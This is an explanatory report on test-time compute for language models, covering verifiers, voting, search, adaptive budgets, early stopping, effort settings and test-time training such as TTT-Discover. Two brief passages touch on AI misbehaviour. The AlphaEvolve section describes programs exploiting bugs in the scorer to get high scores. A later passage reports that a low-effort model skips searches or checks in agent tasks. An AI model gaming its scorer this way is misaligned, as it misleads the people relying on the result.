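Adding more judges helps only if they make different mistakes. Iyengar used verdicts from eight language models on answers to 500 MATH problems. A randomly chosen judge accepted 93% of the right answers but also 51% of the wrong ones, and a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges. Using a majority vote over nine judge calls instead of a single call changed the system's success rate by between −0.3 and +0.1 points. The judges' errors overlapped less on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, where nine calls raised the success rate by 1.2 points with four attempts per question and by 4.8 points with 64.

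Returning the highest-scoring attempt, instead of any acceptable one, had the opposite pattern. Weaver, a score that combines many weak verifiers, picked correct MATH answers 86% to 93% of the time, compared with about 81% for the judges. On GPQA it picked correct answers only about 43% of the time, worse than a single call to one judge. Anyone using a verifier should therefore test it on the kind of question they care about, and test it again when they change the model that writes the answers.

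### Searching before the answer is complete

Best-of-N wastes computation when an attempt goes wrong early and the model continues it for pages. *Beam search* scores partial solutions instead. The model writes several possible first steps, a scorer rates each one, and the system keeps the best few. It extends each of these in several ways, again keeps the best few, and repeats until it has complete solutions. *Tree search* works similarly but can return to a branch it had set aside.

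The gain can be large if the step scores are good. Suppose a solution has ten steps and the model gets each one right 60% of the time. A complete attempt then succeeds 0.6% of the time, and four attempts, or forty steps in all, have a 2.4% chance of including a correct solution. If the model instead writes four candidates for each step, and a perfect scorer keeps a correct one whenever it exists, the chance of success rises to 77% for the same forty steps. The scorer now supplies information after each of the ten steps instead of once at the end. But if it fails to keep a correct candidate one time in ten, the chance drops to 27%, because a mistake at any step ruins the solution.

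In practice, beam search often relies on a much weaker signal than a step score. Agarwal and colleagues tested a version that keeps the text to which the model assigns the highest probability, without judging whether the steps are correct. On mathematics and science questions, widening the beam lowered accuracy or left it unchanged. On the thirty AIME problems of 2024, Qwen3-235B-Instruct, a large open model, scored 33% with beam search and 83% with a majority vote, using similar numbers of tokens. The result shows that a text's probability is a poor guide to its correctness, but the test didn't measure how well search would do with a good step scorer.

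Charlie Snell and colleagues had earlier compared search with revision, in which a model rewrites its own answer. According to Iyengar and Agarwal and colleagues, Snell's team divided computation between the two methods in their 2024 work based on the estimated difficulty of the question, and found that this could achieve more than using a larger model.

### Evolutionary search

Sampling and voting throw away everything the model produced on failed attempts. *Evolutionary search* keeps the better failures and asks the model to improve them. The best-known example is AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025. A user gives it a starting program and a second program that scores any candidate automatically, for example by measuring its speed or the quality of its solution. AlphaEvolve then repeats a cycle:

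1. It selects some earlier programs from a database and puts them into a prompt, along with their scores.
2. A language model proposes changes to one of them.
3. The scoring program runs the changed version.
4. The new program and its score go into the database, where they may become the starting point for a later round.

Selection favours programs with high scores but also keeps a variety of them, so that the search doesn't settle too early on one approach.

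The model's weights stay the same, but its prompt now contains measurements from programs that have run. The system stores its findings and reuses them, so under the test Niu and colleagues propose, it is updating state as well as using computation.

Saving partial progress matters most when a solution needs several unlikely improvements. Suppose it needs five and the model has a 1% chance of finding each. Finding all five in one attempt would take about ten billion tries on average. If the system can recognise and keep each improvement, it needs about 100 tries for each, or 500 in total. This works only if each improvement raises the score. If the first four make no measurable difference, the system has no basis for choosing which changes to keep.

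A faulty scorer does more damage in AlphaEvolve than in best-of-N. If a program gets a high score by exploiting a bug in the scorer, the system will return that program and also base later programs on it. AlphaEvolve therefore suits problems for which someone can write an automatic scorer that is hard to cheat.

### No method wins everywhere

In December 2025, Agarwal and colleagues compared several of these strategies under the same conditions. They tested eight open models on three sets of AIME problems and on GPQA, generating over 30 billion tokens. The strategies included beam search, a majority vote among eight attempts, a method that runs eight attempts at once and returns the first answer to finish, and another that returns the longest.

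They conclude that no strategy is best everywhere, and individual results support this. On the 2024 AIME problems, DeepSeek-R1 scored 87% with the first finished answer and 83% with a vote, while Qwen3-32B scored 40% with the first finished answer and 90% with a vote. There are only thirty problems, so the difference for DeepSeek-R1 is a single problem, and only the Qwen3-32B result is very informative.

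The paper's practical advice varies less than its headline suggests. It recommends a majority vote for every type of model and every level of difficulty when computation is plentiful, and the choice depends on the model only when the budget is tight. The comparison covers only ways of choosing an answer without outside information, and a majority vote is a sensible default among those. It leaves out the methods that could be expected to do best, which use reward models, tests or search guided by step scores.

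The reported savings from stopping early also call for caution. For Qwen3-32B, the first answer took about 3,500 tokens, and Agarwal and colleagues give the total as 3,900. But eight attempts running in parallel would have generated about 28,000 tokens by the time the first one finished. The published total seems to leave out the seven attempts the system abandoned. The user gets an answer sooner, but the saving in computation is much smaller than reported.

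### Training a smaller model and sampling it more

If developers know that users will sample a model many times, they may want to train a smaller model on more text than the standard guide recommends. That guide is the *Chinchilla* rule, named after a 2022 DeepMind model. Under this rule, a developer with a fixed amount of training compute should use about 20 tokens of text for each parameter (weight). But the rule doesn't account for the compute needed to run the model afterwards. The smaller model is weaker per attempt than the Chinchilla choice, but each attempt takes less compute.

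Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, put both costs into one calculation. Training a model with P parameters on D tokens takes about 6PD FLOP, and producing one token takes about 2P. With k attempts, the inference cost per token of answer is 2Pk, so a model half the size can make twice as many attempts for the same money. They predict the error, measured as the negative logarithm of pass@k, with

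error = E + A/P^α + B/D^β + G/k^γ

The last three terms shrink as the model gets larger, is trained on more text or makes more attempts, leaving E. Roberts and colleagues estimated the constants from 106 small models, then looked for the combination of size, text and attempts that gives the lowest error on a fixed budget. A second version, which predicts pass@k directly, led to the same conclusion, that the model should be much smaller than under the Chinchilla rule and trained on far more text.

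Roberts and colleagues checked this on trained models with equal training and inference budgets. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, a model with 37 million parameters scored 49.9%, while the best Chinchilla model, with 455 million, scored 27.3%. By their cost formulas, the small model was trained on roughly 3,100 tokens per parameter and made 27 attempts, while the larger one was trained on about 21 tokens per parameter and made two. Small, heavily trained models did better on all eight tasks. They also did better on the three tasks for which the models were trained further, though the recommended amount of extra text was somewhat lower in those cases.

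The scores are often very low. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, the higher score was 0.14% and the lower was 0.07%. All the models had fewer than a billion parameters, so applying the result to leading models requires extrapolating a very long way. Companies already train small models on far more data than the Chinchilla rule recommends, mainly to make each answer cheaper. Meta trained Llama-2-7B on about 290 tokens per parameter, and Google trained Gemma-7B on about 860.

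A more basic limitation is that pass@k counts a problem as solved if any attempt is right, which assumes a perfect verifier to pick out the right answer. With an imperfect verifier, the advice can reverse. If the verifier accepts 2% of wrong answers, a model that is right 1% of the time can reach at most 34% accuracy, however many answers it samples, while a model that is right 10% of the time can reach 85%. A developer with a proof checker has good reason to sample the small model heavily, but one who relies on a language model as a judge would probably do better with the large one.

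Longer reasoning allows a similar exchange. In the linear problem that Javanmard and colleagues analyse, the squared error after k reasoning steps is at most roughly proportional to

(1 + n / (1 + H))^(−2k)

Here n is the number of examples in each training prompt and H measures how hard the task is. For ten equally important skills, H is 10. One step then reduces this bound about 14-fold for a model trained with 30 examples per prompt, and two steps reduce it about 13-fold for a model trained with 10. More computation at test time can therefore make up for shorter training prompts, but only when the training covered the skills that the task needs.

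### When further reasoning hurts

Researchers call unnecessary or damaging reasoning *overthinking*. According to a survey, *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), accuracy tends to rise with the length of reasoning, reach a peak and then fall, and wrong answers often come with longer chains of reasoning than right ones. This doesn't show that length causes the errors, because hard questions produce both long chains and wrong answers, and a model that is failing to solve a problem may keep writing because it hasn't found a solution.

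Comparing long and short attempts at the same problems removes part of this difficulty. When Agarwal and colleagues did this, DeepSeek-R1's shorter attempts were right more often than its longer ones, both on easy problems (95% against 72%) and on hard ones (61% against 48%). Shorter was not always better, though. Qwen3-32B also did better with short attempts on easy problems, but on hard ones its longer attempts were right 45% of the time and its shorter ones only 22%. Agarwal and colleagues suspect that the two models differ because of the reinforcement-learning method used in training, since R1's method is known to favour some lengths over others, but they did not train models to test this.

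*Thinking Past the Answer* (Caldarella, Talon and colleagues, 2026) takes a more direct approach by interrupting a single chain after every step and making the model answer at once. It calls overthinking *verbose* if the model reaches the right answer early and keeps it, and *harmful* if the model reaches the right answer but ends with a wrong one. Most of the models tested answer questions about images. Stopping each chain the first time it gave the right answer would have raised accuracy by nearly ten points on average. When a model went wrong, the cause was usually faulty logic or a new misreading of the image, and rarely arithmetic.

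Nobody can use this stopping rule in practice, because it requires knowing the right answer. It also gives the model credit for any correct answer it passes through, including a lucky guess. Caldarella and colleagues reply that luck should matter most in multiple-choice questions, but they found harmful overthinking in 24% of free-form questions and only 11% of multiple-choice ones. This is reasonable, though the two kinds of question may differ in other ways. Ordinary early-stopping methods made the chains much shorter but didn't reduce the cases of harmful overthinking.

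In *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking*, Guan, Li and colleagues (2026) sampled 16 answers at each stopping point to reduce the effect of chance. Across six open models and four groups of benchmarks, 64% of the reasoning tokens came after accuracy first peaked, and final accuracy was nine points below that peak. The drop was 17 points on GPQA but under two on MATH.

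These losses are probably too high, because Guan and colleagues choose each peak after seeing the results. Suppose a chain has thirty stopping points and the true accuracy is 50% at all of them. With 16 answers at each point, the highest measured accuracy will average about 75%, so the chain will appear to lose 25 points even though its true accuracy never changed. The effect is smaller when a model is nearly always right, which may partly explain why MATH shows so little loss. The finding that most later steps leave accuracy unchanged is easier to trust. It suggests that long reasoning wastes computation much more often than it turns a correct answer into a wrong one.

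In the linear problem, extra steps increase the error on a skill that training barely covered, which is one reason to expect real harm. Javanmard and colleagues looked for the same effect in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They trained one copy to find greatest common divisors and another to find the roots of polynomials, then tested both on greatest common divisors. When answers were under 1,000 characters, the copy trained on polynomials scored 29% and the original model scored 30%. When answers were between 1,000 and 2,000 characters, the polynomial copy scored 21% and the original 27%. The copy with the relevant training beat the original at both lengths.

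This result fits the theory but is only a weak test of it. The models set their own reasoning length, so the longer answers probably came from harder questions, and the copies did not give long answers to exactly the same questions. To show that length itself is the cause, researchers would have to vary it while keeping the question the same.

### Which tasks gain most

Extra computation helps most when a model sometimes succeeds and a reliable check can identify its successes. Formal mathematics is the best case. A proof checker never accepts an invalid proof, so a system can keep generating attempts for as long as the compute budget allows. If the checker rejects a valid proof or fails to finish checking it, the system usually needs only more attempts. The remaining risk is that someone has stated the theorem wrongly in the formal language, in which case the checker will accept a proof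 of the wrong claim.

Programming comes next, but the benefit depends on how reliably the tests reject wrong programs. Wrong programs rarely passed the public tests in Iyengar's programming-contest data, but they often passed HumanEval's tests. For repairs to real software, the verifier was a language model that read the proposed change. With one attempt per problem, using this verifier lowered the success rate from 32.5% to 25.1%, because it rejected some correct repairs and the system had no second attempt to offer. A better verifier would not have helped with the 26 of 500 software problems that none of 175 submitted systems had solved.

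Voting helps with mathematics problems that have short numerical answers, as long as the model's errors vary. Science questions such as those in GPQA are harder to improve this way, because the judge may accept a convincing wrong answer for the same reason the model produced it. A policy memo or business plan usually can't be chosen by vote or checked with a test. A model can easily write a hundred versions, but a person has to read them and choose the best, so that person's time and judgement limit the gain.

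## Deciding how much compute each question receives

Giving every question the same number of attempts wastes many of them on easy questions and may leave too few for the hard ones. *Adaptive inference* means choosing the amount or kind of computation for each input. The total computation can stay fixed or even fall. *Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation with Evolving In-Context Demonstrations* (2026) describes it as a sequence of decisions, in which the system uses the responses so far to choose which questions should get more computation.

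### A worked example

Suppose a system has 100 questions, 1,000 attempts and a perfect checker. Each attempt has a 90% chance of success on 90 of the questions and a 5% chance on the other ten.

| Attempts per easy question | Attempts per hard question | Easy questions solved | Hard questions solved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 90.0 | 4.0 | 94.0 |
| 3 | 73 | 89.9 | 9.8 | 99.7 |

Both rows use 1,000 attempts. After three attempts, an easy question has only a one in a thousand chance of remaining unsolved, so the other seven attempts in the even split add almost nothing to its chance of being solved. On a hard question, going from ten attempts to 73 raises the chance of success from 40% to 98%.

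The result in the second row depends on knowing in advance which questions are hard. A perfect checker removes that requirement, because the system can try every question once, drop the ones it has solved, and repeat. A question with success rate p takes 1/p attempts on average, so the whole set takes about 90/0.9 + 10/0.05 = 300 attempts. An even split would need 135 attempts per question, or 13,500 in total, for a 99% chance of solving every question.

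Much of the gain depends on how reliably the checker rejects wrong answers. If it also accepts 2% of wrong answers, and the system picks at random among the accepted ones, the even split solves 93.5 questions and the uneven split solves 96.9. The advantage drops from 5.7 questions to 3.4 because the extra attempts go to the questions where false acceptances reduce accuracy most.

### Estimating difficulty along the way

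Zuo and Zhu (2025), in *Strategic Scaling of Test-Time Compute*, turned this procedure into an algorithm. They treat the task as a *bandit problem*, like that of a gambler choosing which slot machine to play next. In each round, the model writes a new answer to every open question, a scorer rates it, and the algorithm closes the question if the score passes a threshold. They prove that, with an accurate scorer, the number of attempts needed grows with the sum of 1/p over the questions. If attempts are split evenly, the number needed grows with the number of questions times 1/p for the hardest one. In the example above, that means 300 attempts for the algorithm and 2,000 for an even split, ignoring logarithmic factors.

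In the experiments, an even split needed about two to four times as many attempts to match the algorithm. The largest gain in coverage on 500 MATH problems was 11.1 percentage points, for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. That model's final accuracy, the share of questions for which the system returned a right answer, rose by only 1.4 points. On the 2025 AIME, coverage rose by 10.8 points and final accuracy by 3.3, which is one problem out of thirty.

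An algorithm that stops working only on solved questions will eventually put its whole remaining budget into questions the model cannot solve. Zuo and Zhu's basic version did poorly on a set of MATH problems that were still unsolved after 16 attempts. A variant that favours questions with more varied answers did better, because the small model they used often gave incomplete or badly formatted responses to questions it couldn't solve, and these count as little variety. A stronger model might well give many different, well-formed wrong answers to such questions, and the variant would then mistakenly favour those questions.

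A chat service can't move attempts between questions in this way because the questions arrive one at a time. Zuo and Zhu tested a version that handles each question as it arrives and limits the number of attempts. This version performed about as well as the one that sees all the questions at once.

Researchers can measure a problem's difficulty more directly once they have many answers to it. Agarwal and colleagues compared average accuracy on each problem with average response length, and found that models write more on the problems they more often get wrong. Neither measure is available in time to set the budget for a first answer, but a system could use the length of that answer to decide whether to generate a second.

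### Stopping when the answer seems settled

A system can also save computation by cutting a chain of reasoning short. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) reports that Qwen3-4B, a small open model, wrote an average of 760 more tokens after reaching its final answer. Stopping early saved 500 to 900 tokens per question, but often lowered accuracy by 1% to 5%. The point where the answer settled is easy to find in a finished chain, but much harder to recognise while the model is still writing.

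One common method periodically interrupts the chain of reasoning with a *probe*, a phrase such as "Final Answer:" that prompts the model to answer, and stops once several probes in a row give the same answer. Mo, Zhao and Geng (2026), in *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning*, tested 3,520 versions of this rule on stored chains from two models and three mathematics benchmarks. On the data they used for selection, no version met any of the three standards for accuracy and saving that they had set in advance. On one MATH problem, the model gave the wrong answer, 37, to ten probes in a row. A rule requiring three matching answers would have stopped it at token 256, but it reached the correct answer, 46, when allowed to continue.

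A probe forces the model to give an answer even if it hasn't worked one out. Mo and colleagues probed the same unfinished chains with two different wordings. In the first tenth of a chain the two answers differed 54% of the time, compared with 16% near the end, so many early answers depended on the wording of the probe. Agreement between probes is much weaker evidence than a majority vote among separate attempts, because every probe uses the same chain, including any mistake in it.

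Requiring more agreement before stopping helps, but it reduces the saving. When the rule required twelve matching probes, it saved 32% of tokens, but about one stop in nine returned an answer that the model would later have abandoned. Of those 216 stops, 155 returned a wrong answer when the model would have ended with a right one, and only 16 did the reverse.

*interwhen* (2026) is more favourable, reporting that stopping on a stable answer saved tokens for every model and dataset tested without lowering accuracy. However, for each combination of model and dataset, it used whichever number of matching answers saved the most tokens with no loss of accuracy. This kind of selection can be misleading. Mo and colleagues found that 478 of their rules met at least one standard on the training data, but none did on the next set of problems. The rule may still be useful to a developer with a narrow,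 stable workload who can tune it and then check it on new questions. *Answer Convergence as a Signal for Early Stopping in Reasoning* (2025) found that early stopping worked well on simple factual questions but less consistently on MATH and GPQA.

Confidence may be a better signal for when to stop than agreement. A method called DEER waits for a natural break in the reasoning, prompts the model for a trial answer, and stops if the model gives that answer a high enough probability. In Mo and colleagues' tests, it used 28% fewer tokens and lost half a percentage point of accuracy, while the best agreement rule lost six points for the same saving. But *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) found that a confidence threshold still caused many failures on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, even at strict settings. On GPQA, failures became less common only when the saving was small. DEER's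 results are promising on the benchmarks Mo and colleagues used, but they may not hold elsewhere.

Confidence scores can also reflect a chain's length rather than the quality of its reasoning. DeepConf averages a model's confidence over 2,048 tokens at a time and scores each chain by its lowest average, which a system can use to drop or stop weak chains before a vote. *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?* (Mallappa, 2026) tested this score on 8,000 chains from a model with 1.5 billion weights. On MATH problems, a right chain outscored a wrong one for the same problem 58.5% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Preferring the shorter chain worked 71.5% of the time, and once Mallappa removed the effect of length, the confidence score did no better than chance. A longer chain has more averages that could be low, so its score tends to be lower even if its reasoning is sound. Stopping chains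 on low confidence was no better than generating fewer of them. The test covered one small model, and only 31 of the 200 MATH problems had both right and wrong answers to compare, but preferring shorter chains takes so little compute that any confidence method ought to beat it.

### Choosing a model, or training one to choose

A *router* reads a question and sends it to one of several models. A *cascade* starts with a cheap model and moves to an expensive one only if the first answer fails a check. Suppose the cheap model costs one cent per question and solves 80% of them, and the expensive one costs 20 cents. With a perfect checker, the cascade costs an average of 1 + 0.2 × 20 = 5 cents per question, a quarter of the price of always using the expensive model. A router avoids the failed first attempt, but it estimates difficulty from the question alone, so it may send a short question with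 a hidden complication to the wrong model. A cascade checks an actual answer, but the user waits for both models on the hardest questions.

Developers can also train a single model to adjust the length of its own reasoning, which Niu and colleagues classify as learning to scale. One way is to subtract a penalty for length from the reward for a right answer. If the reward is 1 and the penalty is 0.01 per thousand tokens, another 10,000 tokens are worthwhile only if they raise the chance of success by more than ten percentage points. Training with this reward favours short reasoning on easy questions and allows longer reasoning where it helps. The penalty reflects how much the developer values a right answer, which may be more than a user with a casual question does. Someone checking a bridge design may value it far more than the developer does and want longer reasoning.

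### Effort settings and who controls them

In commercial products, a person chooses a setting and the model adapts to each question within it. Anthropic's *Effort*, a page of developer documentation, lists five levels for its Claude models: low, medium, high, xhigh and max. The level influences how long the model reasons and how many tool calls it makes, but it is "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget". At low effort, the model still reasons about sufficiently difficult problems. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, an application can change the effort level of GPT-6 models partway through a conversation.

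The company that builds an application usually sets the effort level. Otherwise the provider's default applies, and it can change between models. Claude Opus 5 defaults to high and Opus 5.5 to medium, so an application that doesn't specify a level will run at lower effort after upgrading. According to Microsoft's *ReasoningEffort type*, OpenAI's models before GPT-5.1 default to medium, while GPT-5.1 defaults to no reasoning. Anthropic also warns that the same level produces a different amount of thinking on Claude Sonnet 5.5 than on Sonnet 5, and advises developers to test the levels again.

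The wording of a request can also change how much computation it receives. Anthropic's *Steering thinking* explains that adding "Please think hard before responding" to a message encourages the model to reason, while asking for a direct answer discourages it. Users therefore have some influence over the compute budget even if an application offers no effort setting.

Developers are meanwhile losing a more exact control, the ability to set a thinking budget in tokens. Documentation from AWS, Amazon's cloud business, shows that Claude Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview reject requests that set one, while Opus 4.6 still accepts them but will stop doing so. Developers can still cap total output, but the cap works by cutting the response off. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* warns that a model can reach the cap before it writes any visible text, so the customer pays for reasoning and gets no answer.

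### Costs that token counts leave out

Stopping rules can appear to save more tokens than they do. Those that Mo and colleagues examined use tokens on each probe, which earlier work left out of the reported budgets. A system that probes every 64 tokens and allows 32 tokens per answer can add up to half as many tokens again. At that maximum, stopping a chain two-thirds of the way through would save nothing.

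Retrying a question until an attempt succeeds can also add delay, because the attempts run one after another. In the worked example, a hard question takes 20 attempts on average, whereas an even split can run its ten attempts in parallel. Running attempts in batches reduces the wait, but the system may then generate several answers to a question it has already solved. Zuo and Zhu found that batches of up to eight still beat an even split, though by less when the budget was tight.

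Adding processors speeds up a model's answers less than proportionally. In *Are We Scaling the Right Thing?*, Zhao, Lv and colleagues (2025) measured how long models took to answer MATH problems on up to four processors. A model with 14 billion weights ran only 1.7 times as fast on four processors as on one, on average, so each token used about 2.4 times as much processor time. A model with 1.5 billion weights ran slower on several processors than on one. These preliminary tests covered only small models and a single benchmark, but they show that two systems with identical token counts can differ considerably in price and speed.

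Adapting the compute budget can require extra compute. Anthropic explains that changing the effort level between requests makes the cache of earlier text unusable, so the system has to process that text again. Newer models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, have a way to change effort while keeping the cache.

### Which system did the developer test?

A test result describes the configuration that produced it, which includes the model, the effort level and the token limit. One product name can cover many configurations, because a router may choose between models, defaults change, and a model adjusts how much it reasons. If a developer publishes a result under the product name alone, a customer can't tell whether it applies to the configuration that answers their request.

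A developer can reply that it tested the highest setting, so that test already covers anything the product does with less computation. Anthropic's advice for Claude Fable 5.2 supports the first half of this reply, since it reserves the max level mainly for measuring the most the model can do. Testing the highest setting may be enough to support a claim that a system *cannot* do something dangerous, if the test covers every model that the router can select and extra computation does not make the model worse at the task. The evaluator also has to allow for repeated use, since a user with a good checker who makes many attempts at high effort could get further than an evaluator who tries once at max.

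Testing only at maximum effort doesn't work for claims about reliability. Anthropic notes that at low effort, Claude Haiku 5.5 is more likely to skip a search or a check in long agent tasks. Such tests could miss these failures, but a customer who chooses the cheapest setting would run into them. Someone who wants to know whether a system gives safe medical advice, for example, needs results from the setting that patients will use.

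The share of requests sent to each configuration can also change after the test. Suppose a fast configuration makes 10 serious errors per 10,000 requests and a slower one makes 1. If the router goes from sending 50% of requests to the fast configuration to sending 90%, serious errors rise from 5.5 to 9.1 per 10,000, even though neither model has changed. To detect this, the developer would have to record which configuration answered each request and keep testing samples from that record.

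## Training the model on the problem it is solving

*Test-time training* changes a model's weights during use, with data or feedback from the task, whereas longer reasoning, search and adaptive budgets leave the weights as the developer released them. Given a hard problem, a system might make a few hundred attempts, score them, adjust the weights to make the better attempts more likely, and try again.

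Fine-tuning adjusts weights in the same way, but the developer does it before release, can test the result, and gives every customer the same model. Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, point out that even a chatbot retrained every hour would be the same for all its users at any given moment. Test-time training can produce a separate model for each problem, which the system usually discards once it has an answer.

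A model can also learn from examples in its prompt without any change to its weights, but what it learns lasts only while the examples stay there, and space in the prompt is limited. The model that Yuksekgonul and colleagues used could handle 32,768 tokens at once, while they estimated that a full run generated around 400 million. Training lets the model draw on all the attempts in a run, but it can't reread them because they are stored only as small changes to its weights.

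### From regression to puzzles

The idea is older than language models. In the 1970s, statisticians developed locally weighted regression, which finds the past cases most similar to a new one and fits a model to those alone. The model can be a straight line even when the overall relationship is curved, because each line only has to fit the data near one new case.

This doesn't work when no past case is similar enough. Niu and colleagues trace the modern form of the idea to the 2020 paper *Test-Time Training with Self-Supervision for Generalization under Distribution Shifts*. In it, Yu Sun (who later worked on TTT-Discover) and others proposed training on the new input itself. The input has no label, so the system creates an exercise whose answer is already in the input, such as filling in a hidden part of an image. Training on this exercise can improve performance on the main task because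 both rely on the same internal representations.

Ekin Akyürek and colleagues later used test-time training on ARC-AGI, a benchmark of abstract puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid into the second. Their system made altered copies of these pairs and trained on them before answering. AlphaProof, which reached the silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, generated easier versions of each problem and trained on them with reinforcement learning.

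### Rewards from a majority vote

Many questions come with neither worked examples nor a checker. *TTRL* (2025) introduced test-time reinforcement learning, which replaces the checker with a majority vote over the model's attempts and rewards each attempt that matches the most common answer.

*Amplification Effects in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Khattar, Rashid et al., 2026) tested the method on five small models, using problems from the AMC, an American school mathematics competition, with 64 votes per problem. All five models improved on the problems they trained on without seeing the answers. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct went from 24.0% to 37.7%, and Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 6.5% to 14.0%.

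*TTRL* also reports that a trained model can do better than a majority vote of the original model, which seems odd because majority votes were its only training signal. A likely explanation is that the system takes a new vote in each round. After the model improves on problems where the vote was right, a new vote may be right on a problem where an earlier one was wrong.

The reverse can also happen. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a problem 30% of the time, one particular wrong answer 40% of the time, and various other wrong answers the rest of the time. Suppose too that each round of training doubles the odds of the most common answer.

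| Rounds of training | Common wrong answer | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 30% |
| 2 | 73% | 14% |
| 5 | 96% | 2% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 0.07% |

A vote with fixed weights would have returned the same wrong answer but done less damage. Before training, eight attempts have a 94% chance of including the right answer, so a user who later obtained a checker could still find it. After ten rounds of training, 64 attempts have only a 5% chance. By then the attempts also agree almost perfectly, which an operator could easily mistake for confidence. Once all the attempts agree, they earn the same reward, so the training signal disappears and further training doesn't correct the model.

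*Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that the damage from a wrong majority answer builds up during training, and criticises earlier work for treating a wrong majority as a fixed property of the question. Difficult problems are the most exposed because the most common answer is less reliably correct on complex tasks, as *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes.

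The obvious remedy is to use evidence from outside the model. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) checks answers with a tool before they count towards the reward, so that a common wrong answer can lose the vote. Without such a check, it is hard to know when to trust the method. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the field has lacked a formal account of when majority-vote labels are reliable.

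### How TTT-Discover works

In January 2026, Yuksekgonul and colleagues published TTT-Discover, which replaces the vote with a measured score and trains on a single problem. One of their problems was to speed up a *GPU kernel*, a small program that carries out one operation on a graphics processor. This kernel, TriMul, performs a matrix operation used in the protein-structure system AlphaFold.

The run starts with a slow but correct program. At each step, the system chooses eight stored programs and has the model write 64 new versions of each. It runs every version, giving faster programs a higher reward and programs with wrong output zero. It stores the new programs with their rewards, then uses all 512 attempts to update the model's weights once. After 50 steps it returns the fastest program it has found. Apart from the weight update, the cycle is much like evolutionary search.

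Ordinary reinforcement learning tries to raise the average reward, which makes sense for a model that will answer many questions. Here only the best program counts, and the other 25,599 attempts can be useless. TTT-Discover therefore trains the model to increase

objective = log(average of e^(βR))

where R is the reward and β controls how strongly the best attempts dominate. Suppose one strategy always earns a reward of 1, while a riskier one earns 3 a tenth of the time and otherwise nothing. The average favours the safe strategy, by 1 to 0.3. With β set to 2, the objective favours the risky one, by 3.7 to 2. In 512 attempts, the risky strategy is almost certain to produce a 3.

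The system sets β separately for each starting program, by limiting how far an update may shift the model's behaviour. A fixed high value makes early training unstable, and a fixed low value provides too little signal later, when improvements become very small.

The choice of starting programs follows a rule adapted from game-playing systems. Each stored program gets a priority:

priority = Q + c × P × √(1 + T) / (1 + n)

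Q is the best reward among the programs derived directly from this one, or its own reward if the system has not yet used it. P is larger for programs that rank higher in the store. T is the number of times the system has started from any stored program, n is the number of times it has started from this one or its descendants, and c is a constant. The second term stops the search from returning to the same few programs. After 99 starts, it equals 10cP for a program that the system has never used and cP for an equally ranked one that it has used nine times.

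Yuksekgonul and colleagues used gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI with about 120 billion weights. They trained it with LoRA, a common technique that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. They put the cost at about $500 per run.

### Records and failures

Yuksekgonul and colleagues compared the system with 25,600 separate attempts by the same model with its weights fixed. They report results for every problem they tried, including those where they set no record.

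| Problem | Better if | Best human | Best earlier AI | 25,600 attempts, fixed weights | TTT-Discover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriMul kernel on an H100 (microseconds) | lower | 1,371 | none | 5,390 | 1,161 |
| Erdős's overlap problem | lower | 0.380927 | 0.380924 | 0.380906 | 0.380876 |
| First autocorrelation inequality | lower | 1.50973 | 1.50314 | 1.51004 | 1.50287 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality | higher | 0.9015 | 0.9610 | 0.9344 | 0.9591 |
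| MLA kernel on an AMD chip (microseconds) | lower | 1,654 | none | 2,286 | 1,669 |

In the most striking result, the TriMul program took 15% less time than the best human entry on the H100, the chip used for scoring during training. It took less than half the time of the best human entry on the older A100, which the system had never used for scoring.

Paul Erdős posed the overlap problem in 1955. The task is to split the whole numbers from 1 to 2n into two groups of equal size so that the most common difference between a number in the first group and a number in the second occurs as few times as possible, relative to n. Nobody knows the exact limit for large n, but any valid construction proves an upper bound. AlphaEvolve had lowered the best human bound by 0.000003. Repeated sampling with fixed weights lowered AlphaEvolve's bound by 0.000018, and TTT-Discover lowered it by 0.000048, so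 sampling without training on the problem achieved more than a third of TTT-Discover's improvement.

TTT-Discover fell short of the record that a later version of AlphaEvolve had set on the second autocorrelation inequality, a related problem about functions. It also failed to beat the best human on the MLA kernel, which performs an operation used in DeepSeek's models. This may be partly because the system scored these programs on Nvidia chips during training, since too few of the AMD chips were available. Its entries would have finished first in two past programming contests, one of them by only 65 points out of about 567,000.

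### How much the training contributed

The difference between 5,390 and 1,161 microseconds exaggerates the effect of training, because the 25,600 separate attempts also had no access to earlier programs. Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested the two components separately on the H100 kernel, this time with their own timing software:

| Best time in microseconds | Each attempt starts afresh | Attempts build on earlier programs |
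|---|---|---|
| No training | 5,352 | 2,061 |
| Training for the average | 5,329 | 1,986 |
| Training for the best outcome | 5,274 | 1,203 |

Training achieved almost nothing when every attempt started afresh. Reusing earlier programs cut the time by more than half without any training, and the full method cut the remaining time by 42%. The objective mattered a great deal, since training for the average barely improved on reuse alone. Each figure comes from a single run, so small differences mean little, but the gap between the full method (1,203) and training for the average (1,986) is large.

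These results bear on whether a trained system exceeds its pretrained model. With its original weights, the model did not produce a comparable program in 25,600 separate attempts, or in the same number of attempts that built on one another. During training, the system received 25,600 measurements of how fast particular programs ran, which pretraining could not have supplied. At least part of the gain came from this new information, which could also be stored outside the weights.

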